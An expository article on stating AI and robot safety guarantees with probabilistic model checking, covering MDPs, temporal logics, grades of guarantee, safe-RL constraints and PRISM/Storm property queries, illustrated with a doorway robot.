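# Stating AI safety guarantees in the language of probabilistic model checking

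## Markov models, policies and temporal logic

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for verifying systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance. The user writes a mathematical model of the system and specifies a property it should have, such as that an airbag deploys when it should or that a network delivers a message within a second. A program called a model checker then works out whether the property holds in the model, or how probable it is. Simulation can estimate the same probabilities from sample runs, but a model checker takes account of every run the model allows, including runs too rare to appear in a sample. This makes it attractive to people concerned about rare disasters. However, its answer applies only to the model, so if the model's numbers are wrong, even a precise answer may be wrong about the real system.

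Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to the 1980s, when computer scientists had trouble proving randomised algorithms correct, especially where several processes ran at once. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, asked whether such a program meets its specification with probability 1, whatever order a scheduler runs its steps in. In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson introduced PCTL, a logic for putting numerical bounds on probabilities. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, showed how to compute the exact probability that a purely random program satisfies a formula of LTL, an older logic without probability bounds. They also showed that when there is a scheduler, the running time grows only quadratically with the size of the program but doubly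 exponentially with the length of the specification, and that no algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential growth in the worst case. They found this tolerable because programs tend to be long and specifications short. The tools PRISM and Storm later implemented this theory for general use. Storm is the younger of the two, and Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe it as a decade old. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker observe that in recent years users have moved from checking finished designs towards having the tool find a good way for the system to behave, which brings the field close to reinforcement learning.

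### The doorway

A robot whose only action is to move fast is waiting at a doorway. Each time it moves, it gets through with probability 0.9, collides with probability 0.01, and is still waiting with probability 0.09. The system has three states (waiting, through and collision), and the robot never leaves the last two. This is a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The full definition in Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues' *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* also includes a starting state and labels each state with the facts that hold there, since properties refer to those labels.

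Probabilities that depend only on the present state restrict what the model can represent. A robot that has failed twenty times has the same chances as one that has just arrived. If the real robot's motor overheats with repeated attempts, the modeller has to include temperature in the state.

A *path* is the sequence of states visited in one complete run. The probability that a path begins "waiting, waiting, through" is the product of the step probabilities, 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081. Strictly, this is the probability of the set of all infinite paths that share that beginning. The probabilities of more complicated sets are found from sets like this by adding and taking complements. For example, the chance that the robot ever collides is the sum of the probabilities that it collides on the first attempt, on the second, and so on, which is 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.09² × 0.01 + … = 0.01/0.91 = 1/91,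 or about 0.011. Katoen, in *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape*, illustrates the same reasoning with Knuth and Yao's method for imitating a die with a coin. The method is fair even though it sometimes loops back and flips again, because the paths to each face have probabilities 1/8, 1/32, 1/128 and so on, which add up to exactly 1/6.

We now give the robot a second action, moving slowly. When it moves slowly, it gets through with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps waiting, with no chance of a collision. With two actions available in the waiting state, the model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). In each state of an MDP, something picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. The idea comes from operations research. In *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, Baier, Hermanns and Katoen cite a 1957 problem of Bellman's about when to inspect a machine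 that sometimes breaks down and sometimes produces defective items.

The rule that picks the action is a *policy*. Verification papers also use the words strategy, scheduler and adversary for the same thing. A simple policy looks only at the current state and always gives the same answer there. A more elaborate one may toss coins, or consult everything that has happened so far. Once somebody fixes the policy, no choice remains and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, so the sums above apply again. If the policy uses its memory of the past, the states of the new chain have to carry that memory too. Four policies for the doorway give these results:

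| Policy | Ever collides | Ever gets through | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.0110 | 0.9890 | 1.1 |
| Fast or slow by a fair coin, each step | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 2.0 |
| Slow five times, then fast | 0.0065 | 0.9935 | 4.7 |
| Always slow | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The 1 in the bottom row is a probability. The model contains a path on which the slow robot waits forever, but that path has probability zero. Whether it matters depends on how strong a guarantee is needed.

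### Temporal logic

Claims about the robot are claims about its paths, and temporal logic is a compact notation for them. *F collision*, read "eventually collision", holds on a path that reaches a collision at some point. *G ¬collision*, read "always no collision", holds on a path that never reaches one, so it is the negation of the first formula. *¬collision U through*, read "no collision until through", is stricter than the English suggests, because it requires the robot to get through at some point, with no collision before then. The operator *X* means "in the next state".

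A step bound sets a deadline. For example, *F≤10 through* holds if the robot gets through within ten steps. Such bounds can change which policy is best. Without a deadline, always going slowly maximises the robot's chance of getting through. With a ten-step deadline, always going slowly succeeds with probability 0.65, and always going fast with probability 0.989. The best policy goes slowly while at least four steps remain and fast when fewer remain, and succeeds with probability 0.994. This policy has to count steps, so it cannot depend on the current state alone.

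LTL, short for linear temporal logic, builds longer formulas by nesting these operators. Take

G (waiting → F through)

The formula reads "always, if the robot is waiting, then eventually it is through." It is true or false of a single path and contains no probabilities. In the doorway example, the probability that a path satisfies it is 90/91 if the robot always goes fast and 1 if it always goes slowly. Nested operators can also express that something happens repeatedly. For example, *G F charged* means that the battery is full infinitely often.

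PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, puts the probability inside the formula:

P≤0.02 [ F collision ]

The formula means that the probability of eventually colliding is at most 0.02. Whether it holds in a state depends on the paths that start there. It holds in the waiting state, where the probability cannot exceed 1/91, and fails in the collision state, where the collision has already happened. If the engineer had written 0.01, the figure for a single fast attempt, the formula would also have failed in the waiting state, because a robot that is still waiting may try again. The 0.01 bound would have been correct with F≤1 in place of F.

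The two logics also differ in how much computation they require. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, note that LTL's doubly exponential complexity does not arise for formulas that apply a single temporal operator to simple labels, like the collision bound above. For these formulas, the computation grows only linearly with the size of the formula and polynomially with the size of the model. PRISM and Storm accept both kinds of property in a shared notation.

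### Every policy or some policy

In an MDP, the probability of a collision depends on the policy. By convention, the PCTL formula above holds only if that probability is at most 0.02 under every policy the model permits. To check this, a tool computes *Pmax[F collision]*, the highest collision probability under any policy, and compares it with the bound. *Pmin[F collision]* is the lowest such probability.

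For the doorway, Pmax[F collision] is 1/91, from always going fast, and Pmin[F collision] is 0, from always going slowly. The maximum guarantees that the probability of collision is at most 1/91 whatever the robot does. The minimum is what the best available policy achieves, so it is no guarantee for a robot that does not follow that policy. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's 2022 survey calls the first use verification and the second strategy synthesis, since a tool that finds the best value can usually also return the policy that achieves it. For a desirable event the roles of the maximum and minimum swap, so the robot is guaranteed to get through with probability at least Pmin[F through], which is 90/91.

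Whether to use the worst case or the best case depends on what the choice in the model represents. Forejt and colleagues list several things that modellers leave open as choices. Some, such as the behaviour of an unknown environment or the order in which parallel processes run, are outside anyone's control, so only the worst case is useful for a safety claim. The choice may also belong to a controller that the engineer has yet to design, and then it makes sense to ask for the best case.

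"Every policy" includes policies that choose actions at random and policies that depend on the whole history, so there are infinitely many even for a robot with two actions. A tool can still find the maximum because, as Baier and colleagues explain, a finite MDP always has a policy that attains the highest probability of reaching a given set of states using only the current state and no randomness. If x is the highest collision probability from the waiting state, going fast gives 0.01 + 0.09x and going slowly gives 0.9x. Since x must equal the larger of the two, x = 1/91. With a step bound, the tool must also count the remaining steps, as the deadline example showed.

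The best-case probability of an outcome over all policies can be higher than its probability under the policy in use, and the two are easy to confuse. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Their model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.63. That same policy picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, whereas a policy aimed only at the cherries reaches 0.91. Reporting 0.91 for the policy aimed at winning would overstate its chance of picking all the cherries by 14 percentage points, even though both figures are computed correctly.

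### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* that the field's methods specify how the agent changes its policy as a result of experience. A learning robot at the doorway might at first choose between fast and slow almost at random, then gradually come to favour one as it receives rewards.

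Training need not lead the robot to the safe policy. Suppose the designer deducts 1 point for every step and some larger penalty for a collision. Going slowly loses 10 points on average. Going fast loses about 1.1 points plus 1/91 of the penalty, which is less unless the penalty exceeds 810 points. A designer who chose 500 points, thinking it severe, would be training the robot towards the most dangerous policy in the table. Pmin[F collision] is 0 whatever the penalty, so it gives no assurance that the trained robot will avoid collisions.

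Pmax[F collision] applies to this robot at every stage of its training. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) defines an agent as a function from its history so far to the probabilities of its next action. Inside the agent, a learning rule uses the history to pick the next policy, so an engineer watching from outside sees the policy change from day to day. But the learning rule and the policies it picks together form one fixed function from histories to actions, which is exactly what Forejt and colleagues mean by a policy that may use memory and chance. Similarly, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows that any agent can be regarded as searching through history-dependent policies, in a search that either goes on forever or stops at some point. Pmax covers both cases, provided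 that nothing the agent learns from reveals in advance how the chance events at the door will turn out.

The bound therefore holds for each approach to the doorway, whatever the robot has learned on earlier ones, but not for all the approaches together. A robot that goes fast at a hundred doorways in a row has about a 0.67 chance of colliding at least once, so a claim about the whole training run needs a model of the whole run.

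Many deployed agents no longer learn. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it and retrain when performance drops. Freezing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and checking that chain alone often gives a stronger guarantee than the worst case over all policies. The paper also describes systems for which such a check would soon be out of date. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and repeats a cycle of release and data collection every one and a half to two hours. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to riders and updates itself from the results of its matches. For agents like these, a bound over all policies has the advantage that it need not be recomputed after each update.

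Both groups of researchers think that MDPs are the wrong foundation for agents that never stop learning, and part of their case applies to model checking too. An ordinary MDP has fixed transition probabilities. Behdin and colleagues point to hardware that ages, users whose tastes shift in response to what the system shows them, and events that no training run contained. A modeller can include some of these changes in the state if somebody foresees them. The bound doesn't cover the rest, because it holds for any policy the robot adopts but only while the transition probabilities in the doorway model stay accurate. If worn wheels raise the chance of a collision on each fast attempt from 0.01 to 0.03, and the chance of getting through falls by the same amount, the true maximum probability of a collision rises from 0.011 to 0.033, while a check of the old model still returns 0.011.

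## What sure, almost-sure and quantitative guarantees each say

Worn wheels triple the fast robot's risk of a collision but leave the slow robot's at zero, because in the model a slow move cannot end in a collision. The slow robot's bound depends only on which moves are possible, while the fast robot's also depends on how probable they are. Theorists distinguish four grades of guarantee by how they treat unlikely paths, and the grade largely determines which parts of the model must be right.

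### The four grades

Fix an MDP, a starting state and a policy. The policy *allows* an infinite path if every finite beginning of that path has positive probability. A property φ is a set of paths, for example all those that never reach a collision, and Pr(φ) is the probability that the actual path is one of them. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define the grades for a more general model. When the transition probabilities are known, their definitions come to this:

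- *Sure*: every path the policy allows is in φ.
- *Almost-sure*: Pr(φ) = 1.
- *Limit-sure*: for every ε > 0, however small, some policy achieves Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − ε.
- *Quantitative*: Pr(φ) ≥ p, for a stated number p.

For a harmful event, the quantitative bound becomes an upper bound, such as "at most 0.02". A sure property is also almost-sure, and a property that some policy satisfies almost surely is also limit-sure. Unlike the others, a limit-sure guarantee describes a family of policies. An engineer who relies on one can't deploy the whole family and has to choose an ε, which gives the robot a quantitative guarantee.

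If the robot always goes slowly, none of its paths contains a collision, so "no collision" is sure. Getting through is almost-sure, because the probability of still waiting after n attempts is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. It is not sure, because the policy allows a path on which the robot waits forever. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) gives the same reasoning for a sender that repeats a message over an unreliable network until it arrives.

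An almost-sure guarantee of success sets no deadline. The slow robot needs ten attempts on average, but about 0.5% of such robots are still waiting after fifty. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of getting through on each attempt would also get through almost surely. The robot that always goes fast can have only a quantitative guarantee, because its chance of a collision is 1/91.

Limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide when a single agent in a finite MDP has a single goal of this kind, because some policy always attains the highest probability. With a team of agents, they can differ. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that must pass a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard, who knows their policies, scans one of them. If the guard scans a robot as it crosses, that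 robot goes back to try again. If a robot crosses alone and unscanned, the team wins. If both cross at once, they jam in the door and break.

If the robots could share a coin, they would toss it to decide who crosses, and they would win almost surely. Without one, each has to randomise separately. Suppose each crosses with probability ε. Whichever robot the guard scans, a round ends in success with probability ε(1 − ε) and in breakage with probability ε². The chance of eventual success is therefore

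ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

The robots can make this probability as close to 1 as they like, but not equal to 1, because neither robot ever crosses when ε = 0. Higher reliability also takes longer. Each round is the last with probability ε, so 99% reliability takes 100 rounds on average and 99.9% takes 1,000.

### Why sure and almost-sure coincide for safety

In a discrete model, a safety violation that has probability zero is impossible. People who want a hard guarantee often worry about probability zero because, in general, an event with that probability can still be possible. But a path that violates a safety property does so within finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair the violation. Every finite path the model can take has positive probability, so any possible violation does too.

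If a safety property φ holds with probability 1 under a policy, then the policy allows no path that violates φ, so φ is sure. To prove this, suppose the policy allows a violating path. The violation has already happened within some finite beginning of that path, so every path with the same beginning also violates φ. The probability of this set of paths is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and Pr(φ) is less than 1. Any positive probability of violation, however small, rules out Pr(φ) = 1. The fast robot's chance of colliding on exactly its fiftieth attempt is 0.09⁴⁹ × 0.01, about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴, and that alone would prevent "no collision" from being almost-sure.

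An engineer who shows that a collision has probability zero in such a model has therefore shown that no path contains one. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) states this equivalence for Markov chains and points out that it fails for "eventually" properties. Brice and colleagues prove that if a team can make the probability of staying safe forever arbitrarily close to 1, some policy makes it exactly 1. Their two robots needed the limit-sure grade only because they also had to reach a destination.

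The argument fails for a liveness property such as getting through. The slow robot's endless wait violates the property, but no finite part of the wait does, since the robot might still get through on the next attempt. The probability of waiting forever is a product of infinitely many factors of 0.9, which is zero.

It also fails in continuous spaces. Suppose the robot enters a doorway one metre wide at a point drawn uniformly at random, and only the exact centre is unsafe. A violation would show after one step, but its probability is zero, as is the probability of entering at any other single point, including the one where the robot does enter. "Never at the centre" is therefore almost-sure but not sure. The underlying reason, given in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018), is that a state's outgoing transitions cannot all have positive probability if there are uncountably many of them.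 The gap matters less if the unsafe region has some width, since even a strip one centimetre wide has probability 0.01.

Bounds on probabilities can also behave like safety properties. The claim P≤0.01 [F collision] is false for the fast robot, and two short runs refute it, since a collision on the first attempt and one on the second have a total probability of 0.0109. The claim that the probability is strictly less than 1/91 is also false, because the probability is exactly 1/91. But any finite list of colliding runs has a total probability below 1/91, so no finite list of them refutes the claim. Katoen and colleagues prove that this difference between "at most" and "less than" holds generally for bounds on the probability of reaching a bad state. The advantage of using "at most" in a safety case is that if the claim is wrong about the model, a reviewer can show this with a finite list of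 runs.

### Risk that accumulates

Risk builds up over many steps as it did over a hundred doorways, even when each step is very safe. Suppose a warehouse robot has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious fault at every step, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one fault in n steps is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

The cumulative risk is 0.1% after 1,000 steps and 63% after a million. At ten steps a second, a million steps take less than 28 hours. To keep the risk over that period at 1%, the robot would need a risk per step of about 10⁻⁸.

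With no time limit, the probability of a fault is 1, so the only upper bound that holds is "at most 1", which is true of any event. The probability is also 1 for a far worse robot with a 1% chance of a fault at each step, so an unbounded claim can't distinguish the two. Over 10,000 steps, this robot, with its one-in-a-million chance of a fault per step, has a 1% chance of a fault, while the worse robot is practically certain to have one.

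The doorway robot's total risk stayed at 1/91 without a deadline because its exposure ends when it gets through. A bound with no time limit can therefore be informative for a task that finishes. For a system that runs indefinitely, the claim itself needs to state a period, such as a shift or a year.

For an agent that becomes safer with practice, the probability of ever having a fault depends on how quickly the risk per step falls. If the chance of a fault at step k is 10⁻⁶/k², that probability is below two in a million. If the chance is 10⁻⁶/k, the agent eventually has a fault with probability 1, but the accumulated risk after a billion steps is still only about two in 100,000. The unbounded probability of 1 is correct, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to use the agent for a year.

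### Expected cost and the probability of harm

Researchers who train agents under safety constraints often limit an average instead of a probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint. Among the most popular is a limit on expected cumulative cost. The designer assigns each step a cost c between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its reward subject to

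E[ Σ γʰ c(sₕ, aₕ) ] ≤ ξ,

where sₕ and aₕ are the state and action at step h, ξ is the limit and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The survey also covers the *joint chance constraint*, which limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during the run. This is the quantitative grade with a deadline.

The two constraints are related. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Then

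Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N],

because every run with at least one unsafe step contributes at least 1 to the count. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, a limit of 0.01 on expected cost therefore keeps the probability of harm at or below 0.01. A limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the probability. One robot might take a single unsafe step in every run. Another might stay safe in 99% of runs and spend 100 steps in the unsafe area in the rest. Both average one unsafe step per run, but their probabilities of ever being unsafe are 1 and 0.01. If harm builds up with time, as with overheating, the average may be the right thing to limit. If a single step can kill someone, it is the wrong one.

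Even the inequality can fail when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a robot that is certain to collide at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.01 on expected discounted cost. The doorway robot can collide only once, so if a collision has an undiscounted cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability of collision, which is 1/91 when the robot always goes fast.

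Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that robotics requirements are often naturally expressed as probabilities, such as a cap on the chance of hitting an obstacle. They extended a training method for expected-cost constraints to handle probabilistic constraints, which require the agent to stay in a safe set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. They note that an expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one if the cost is chosen suitably, but the two are not equivalent. They used the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

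Training results often add a second probability to the first. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, the expected cost stays below its limit in every selected episode. Individual runs may still exceed the limit, as the paper states explicitly. Someone who read such a theorem as "safe with probability 0.95" would be mistaking confidence in an average for a probability of harm.

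Wachi and colleagues also list a constraint that the total cost must stay within the budget with probability 1. In a discrete model, this is equivalent to the sure grade. Costs are never negative, so a run that goes over budget does so after finitely many steps and cannot come back under it, and the proof for safety properties applies.

### What each grade depends on

Sure guarantees do not depend on how likely each outcome is. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* that one can analyse them by replacing chance with an adversary. To find the states from which an agent can surely reach a goal, one starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds any state that has an action whose possible outcomes are all already in the set, until nothing changes. In the doorway, this procedure never adds the waiting state,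 because a slow move may leave the robot waiting and a fast move may end in a collision.

Whether an almost-sure guarantee holds in a finite MDP depends on which transitions have positive probability, but not on how large those probabilities are. Baier and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the states from which some policy reaches a goal with probability 1. It deletes every state that cannot reach the goal and every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats until nothing changes. In the door example, the procedure does not use the values 0.1 and 0.9. It deletes the collision state, because nothing leads from there to the other side of the door, and the fast action, because it might lead to a collision. The waiting state remains because the goal is still reachable through the slow action, so getting through is almost-sure for some policy.

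Whether a finite model reaches a given state with probability 1 depends only on which moves are possible, but in an infinite model it can also depend on their probabilities. For example, suppose a counter starts at 1 and at each step goes up by one with probability p and otherwise down by one. It reaches zero with probability 1 if p is at most one half, and with a smaller probability if p is larger, even though the possible moves are the same in both cases.

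Qualitative guarantees, which use no number other than 1, thus still hold despite errors that would invalidate a quantitative one. However, they don't limit how long success may take. If the slow robot's chance per attempt were 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would still get through almost surely, but would need 1,000 attempts on average, and 95% of such robots would still be waiting after fifty. A guarantee of any grade can also fail if the modeller left a collision out of the model, believing it impossible.

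### When the agent cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the system's state is fully observable, but real agents have sensors that miss things. In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the policy receives an observation instead of the state, and different states can produce the same observation. The division between qualitative and quantitative questions then no longer holds, as a small example shows.

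A blind robot, which never learns where it is, is in a corridor between two rooms and has two actions, *go* and *wait*. In the corridor, going takes it to the left or right room with probability one half each, and waiting does nothing. If it goes from the left room, it wins, and if it goes from the right room, it loses. If it waits in a room, it stays there with probability 0.6 in the left room and 0.4 in the right room, and otherwise drifts back to the corridor.

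After its first move, let the robot repeat the following routine: wait n times, then go. Staying put for n steps is evidence of being in the left room, so long waits favour winning. The robot eventually wins with probability

0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ),

which is 0.983 for n = 10 and 0.9997 for n = 20. Winning is limit-sure. Now change both probabilities to 0.5. Waiting no longer favours either room, and no policy wins with probability above one half, although exactly the same transitions are possible. A robot that could see would win almost surely in both versions, by going from the corridor and the left room and waiting in the right one.

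Dependence on the exact numbers can make a problem *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. A blind policy without randomness is a list of actions. Asking whether some list reaches a goal with probability above a threshold is the emptiness problem for a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with finite memory that reads symbols and changes state at random. This problem is undecidable, and *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) lists probabilistic planning among the fields whose own undecidability results rely on that fact. Brice and colleagues note that limit-sure reachability, the kind of question in the blind robot example, is also undecidable in general.

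Latha and colleagues collected and extended such results for robust models, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from given ranges at each step. The table covers models where the agent sees everything and models where only the agent's view is restricted.

| Grade | Avoid a bad state, full view | Avoid a bad state, partial view | Reach a goal, full view | Reach a goal, partial view |
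|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Linear time | Exponential time | Linear time | Exponential time |
| Almost-sure | Linear time | Exponential time | Linear time | Exponential time |
| Limit-sure | Linear time | Exponential time | Linear time | Undecidable |
| Quantitative | NP ∩ coNP | Undecidable | NP ∩ coNP | Undecidable |

The problems listed as NP ∩ coNP have short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for them. For an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, polynomial time is enough. "Exponential time" in the table means that the worst cases require it.

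When an agent sees only part of the state, safety is easier to analyse than more complicated goals. An algorithm can decide whether the agent can avoid a bad state for certain, though perhaps slowly, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can do so with probability at least 0.99. For more complicated goals, even the almost-sure question can be undecidable. *Revelations* (2024) points out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy can almost surely stop visiting a given set of states from some point on.

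Some restrictions make the problem decidable again. *Revelations* studies POMDPs in which the agent almost surely learns the exact state eventually. According to Baier and colleagues, the qualitative questions also become decidable, in exponential time, when the policy is limited to finite memory. With a deadline, there are only finitely many observation histories, so an algorithm can in principle try every deterministic policy. For an agent with limited sensors, a claim about the next 1,000 steps can therefore be checked even if the same claim about all time can't.

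### Demanding one thing surely and another with high probability

Engineers usually have several requirements at once. The slow robot meets two, since it surely avoids collisions and almost surely gets through the doorway. Requirements can also conflict. Suppose other robots need the doorway and the robot has a third action, withdrawing, which ends its attempt. It must surely get through or withdraw eventually, so that it never blocks the doorway forever, but it should also get through with as high a probability as possible.

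The robot can go slowly up to N times and withdraw if every attempt fails. It gets through with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 0.995 for N = 50 and 0.99997 for N = 100. No policy that meets the sure demand can reach probability 1, because it must withdraw after finitely many steps if every attempt fails, and that finite run has positive probability. Getting through is therefore limit-sure but no longer almost-sure, even though the two grades coincide for either demand alone. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) proved that adding a sure demand can separate the two grades in an MDP.

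This also shows how a qualitative result can leave out a quantity that an engineer needs. Whatever the chance per attempt, some N achieves 99.5% reliability, but choosing N requires knowing that chance. If an engineer assumed a chance of 0.1 and chose N = 50, but the chance was really 0.05, the robot would get through with probability 0.923.

Computer scientists call the search for such policies *beyond-worst-case synthesis*. The sure demand must hold even if an adversary chose the random outcomes, while the other demand is assessed using the given probabilities. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) studies this problem for parity conditions, a standard form into which any LTL formula can be translated. It shows by example that the agent may need unlimited memory. A robot with two chargers can illustrate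 the example.

Suppose a robot has a solar charger that works with probability 1/2 on each try and a mains charger that always works. It must surely charge infinitely often, meaning on every path, and almost surely use the mains only finitely often, meaning with probability 1. It can do both by making up to two solar tries for the first charge, up to three for the second, up to four for the third and so on, and using the mains only when all the tries for that charge fail. The probabilities of needing the mains are then 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to 1/2, which is the expected number of mains charges over the robot's whole life, so with probability 1 it uses the mains only finitely often. On the path where the solar charger never works, the robot still charges every time, from the mains.

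A robot with finite memory cannot do this. It has to give up on the solar charger after some bounded number of failures m, so every charge has at least a 2⁻ᵐ chance of needing the mains. Over infinitely many charges, the robot therefore uses the mains infinitely often with probability 1, and the probability of meeting the second demand falls from 1 to 0. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) cites this drop as a reason to study finite controllers separately. The drop may matter very little in practice, because a robot that gives up after fifty tries needs the mains only about once in 10¹⁵ charges, which is more charges than any real robot would make.

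Researchers have since worked out how hard it is to decide whether a suitable policy exists:

| Demands on one policy | Complexity | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parity condition surely, another almost surely or above a threshold | NP ∩ coNP | May be infinite | Berthon and colleagues, 2017 |
| Any logical combination of sure, almost-sure, possible and positive-probability conditions | At most NP with an NP oracle | May be infinite, with randomness | Berthon and colleagues, 2020 |
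| An average payoff surely and a higher one almost surely, within windows of fixed length | Polynomial time | Finite | Gaba, 2026 |
| The same, within windows of some bounded length | NP ∩ coNP | Finite | Gaba, 2026 |
| One parity condition surely, another almost surely, against an opponent | coNP-complete | May be infinite | Doyen and Guha, 2026 |

Deciding whether an agent can meet a single parity condition surely is already in NP ∩ coNP, and the 2017 result is encouraging because adding the probabilistic demand keeps the problem in that class. Berthon, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, allowed many more demands, including that something remain possible. They found that a conjunction without any sure demands can be decided in polynomial time. With one sure demand the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, and with several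 it is harder, so most of the difficulty comes from the sure demands.

*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) considers agents that collect a payoff at each step. From some point on, the average payoff has to reach a threshold within a short window, wherever the window starts, so later good stretches can't make up for long bad ones. An agent might have a safe, modest income and the option of gambling on a move to a better position, where each failed gamble briefly violates the modest threshold. The threshold only has to hold from some point on, so the agent can fail any fixed number of gambles and still meet it, but it can't gamble forever. Improving its position is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure, as getting through was for the robot that could withdraw. The number of gambles the agent has to count can grow exponentially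 with the size of the model, so the limit-sure guarantee may require far more memory than the almost-sure one, even though it is weaker.

The problem is harder still with an opponent. Doyen and Guha give an algorithm that also constructs the policy, which switches from one that is good with probability 1 to one that is safe in the worst case, but rarely enough that the almost-sure demand still holds. Yamauchi and Tei, who restrict the agent to finite controllers in games of this kind, distinguish two questions. Deciding whether some controller satisfies the sure demand and meets a stated target, such as 0.99, is coNP-complete. Deciding whether any controller attains the best possible value is harder unless NP equals coNP, and sometimes none does, as with the robot at the blocked doorway. A requirement to be "as reliable as possible" may therefore describe a controller that does not exist.

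## Writing safety claims as properties that PRISM and Storm can check

PRISM and Storm can check most of the guarantees described so far, once somebody has written both the system and the guarantee in a notation that the tools accept. The doorway takes a few lines of PRISM's modelling language, which Storm also reads:

```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = waiting, 1 = through, 2 = collision

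  [fast] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=2) + 0.09:(s'=0);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.9:(s'=0);
  [stay] s>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "through" = s=1;
label "collision" = s=2;

rewards "steps"
  [fast] true : 1;
  [slow] true : 1;
endrewards
```

Each line that begins with an action in square brackets is a command. The condition before the arrow determines when the action is available, and the part after it lists the outcomes with their probabilities, where s' is the new value of s. Two commands apply when s = 0, so the robot has a choice in that state. The labels name sets of states for use in formulas. The last block counts steps. In PRISM, such a count is called a reward, even when a lower count is better.

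The model type declared in the first line affects the result. According to PRISM's manual, if a model declared as a Markov chain has several commands available in one state, PRISM picks among them uniformly at random. If an engineer typed `dtmc` (discrete-time Markov chain) instead of `mdp`, PRISM would therefore analyse a robot that tosses a fair coin at each step, and would return a collision probability of 0.0099 instead of the worst case, 0.0110.

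### Ten questions about the doorway

| Claim or question | Formula | Tool | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path contains a collision | `A [ G !"collision" ]` | PRISM | False |
| The robot almost surely gets through, whatever its policy | `P>=1 [ F "through" ]` | Both | False |
| What is the highest collision probability? | `Pmax=? [ F "collision" ]` | Both | 0.011 |
| What is the lowest? | `Pmin=? [ F "collision" ]` | Both | 0 |
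| The risk within ten steps is at most 0.02 | `P<=0.02 [ F<=10 "collision" ]` | Both | True |
| How long can the attempt last on average? | `R{"steps"}max=? [ F s>0 ]` | Both | 10 steps |
| What share of the time is a collision state occupied in the long run, at worst? | `LRAmax=? [ "collision" ]` | Storm | 0.011 |
| If a robot that always goes fast collides, how likely is it to do so on the first attempt? | `P=? [ F<=1 "collision" ] / P=? [ F "collision" ]` | PRISM | 0.91 |
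| How short can the average attempt be if the collision risk is at most 0.005? | `multi(R{"steps"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.005 [ F "collision" ])` | Both | 5.95 steps |
| The robot can get through even if an opponent picks every outcome | `<<robot>> P>=1 [ F "through" ]` | PRISM-games | False |

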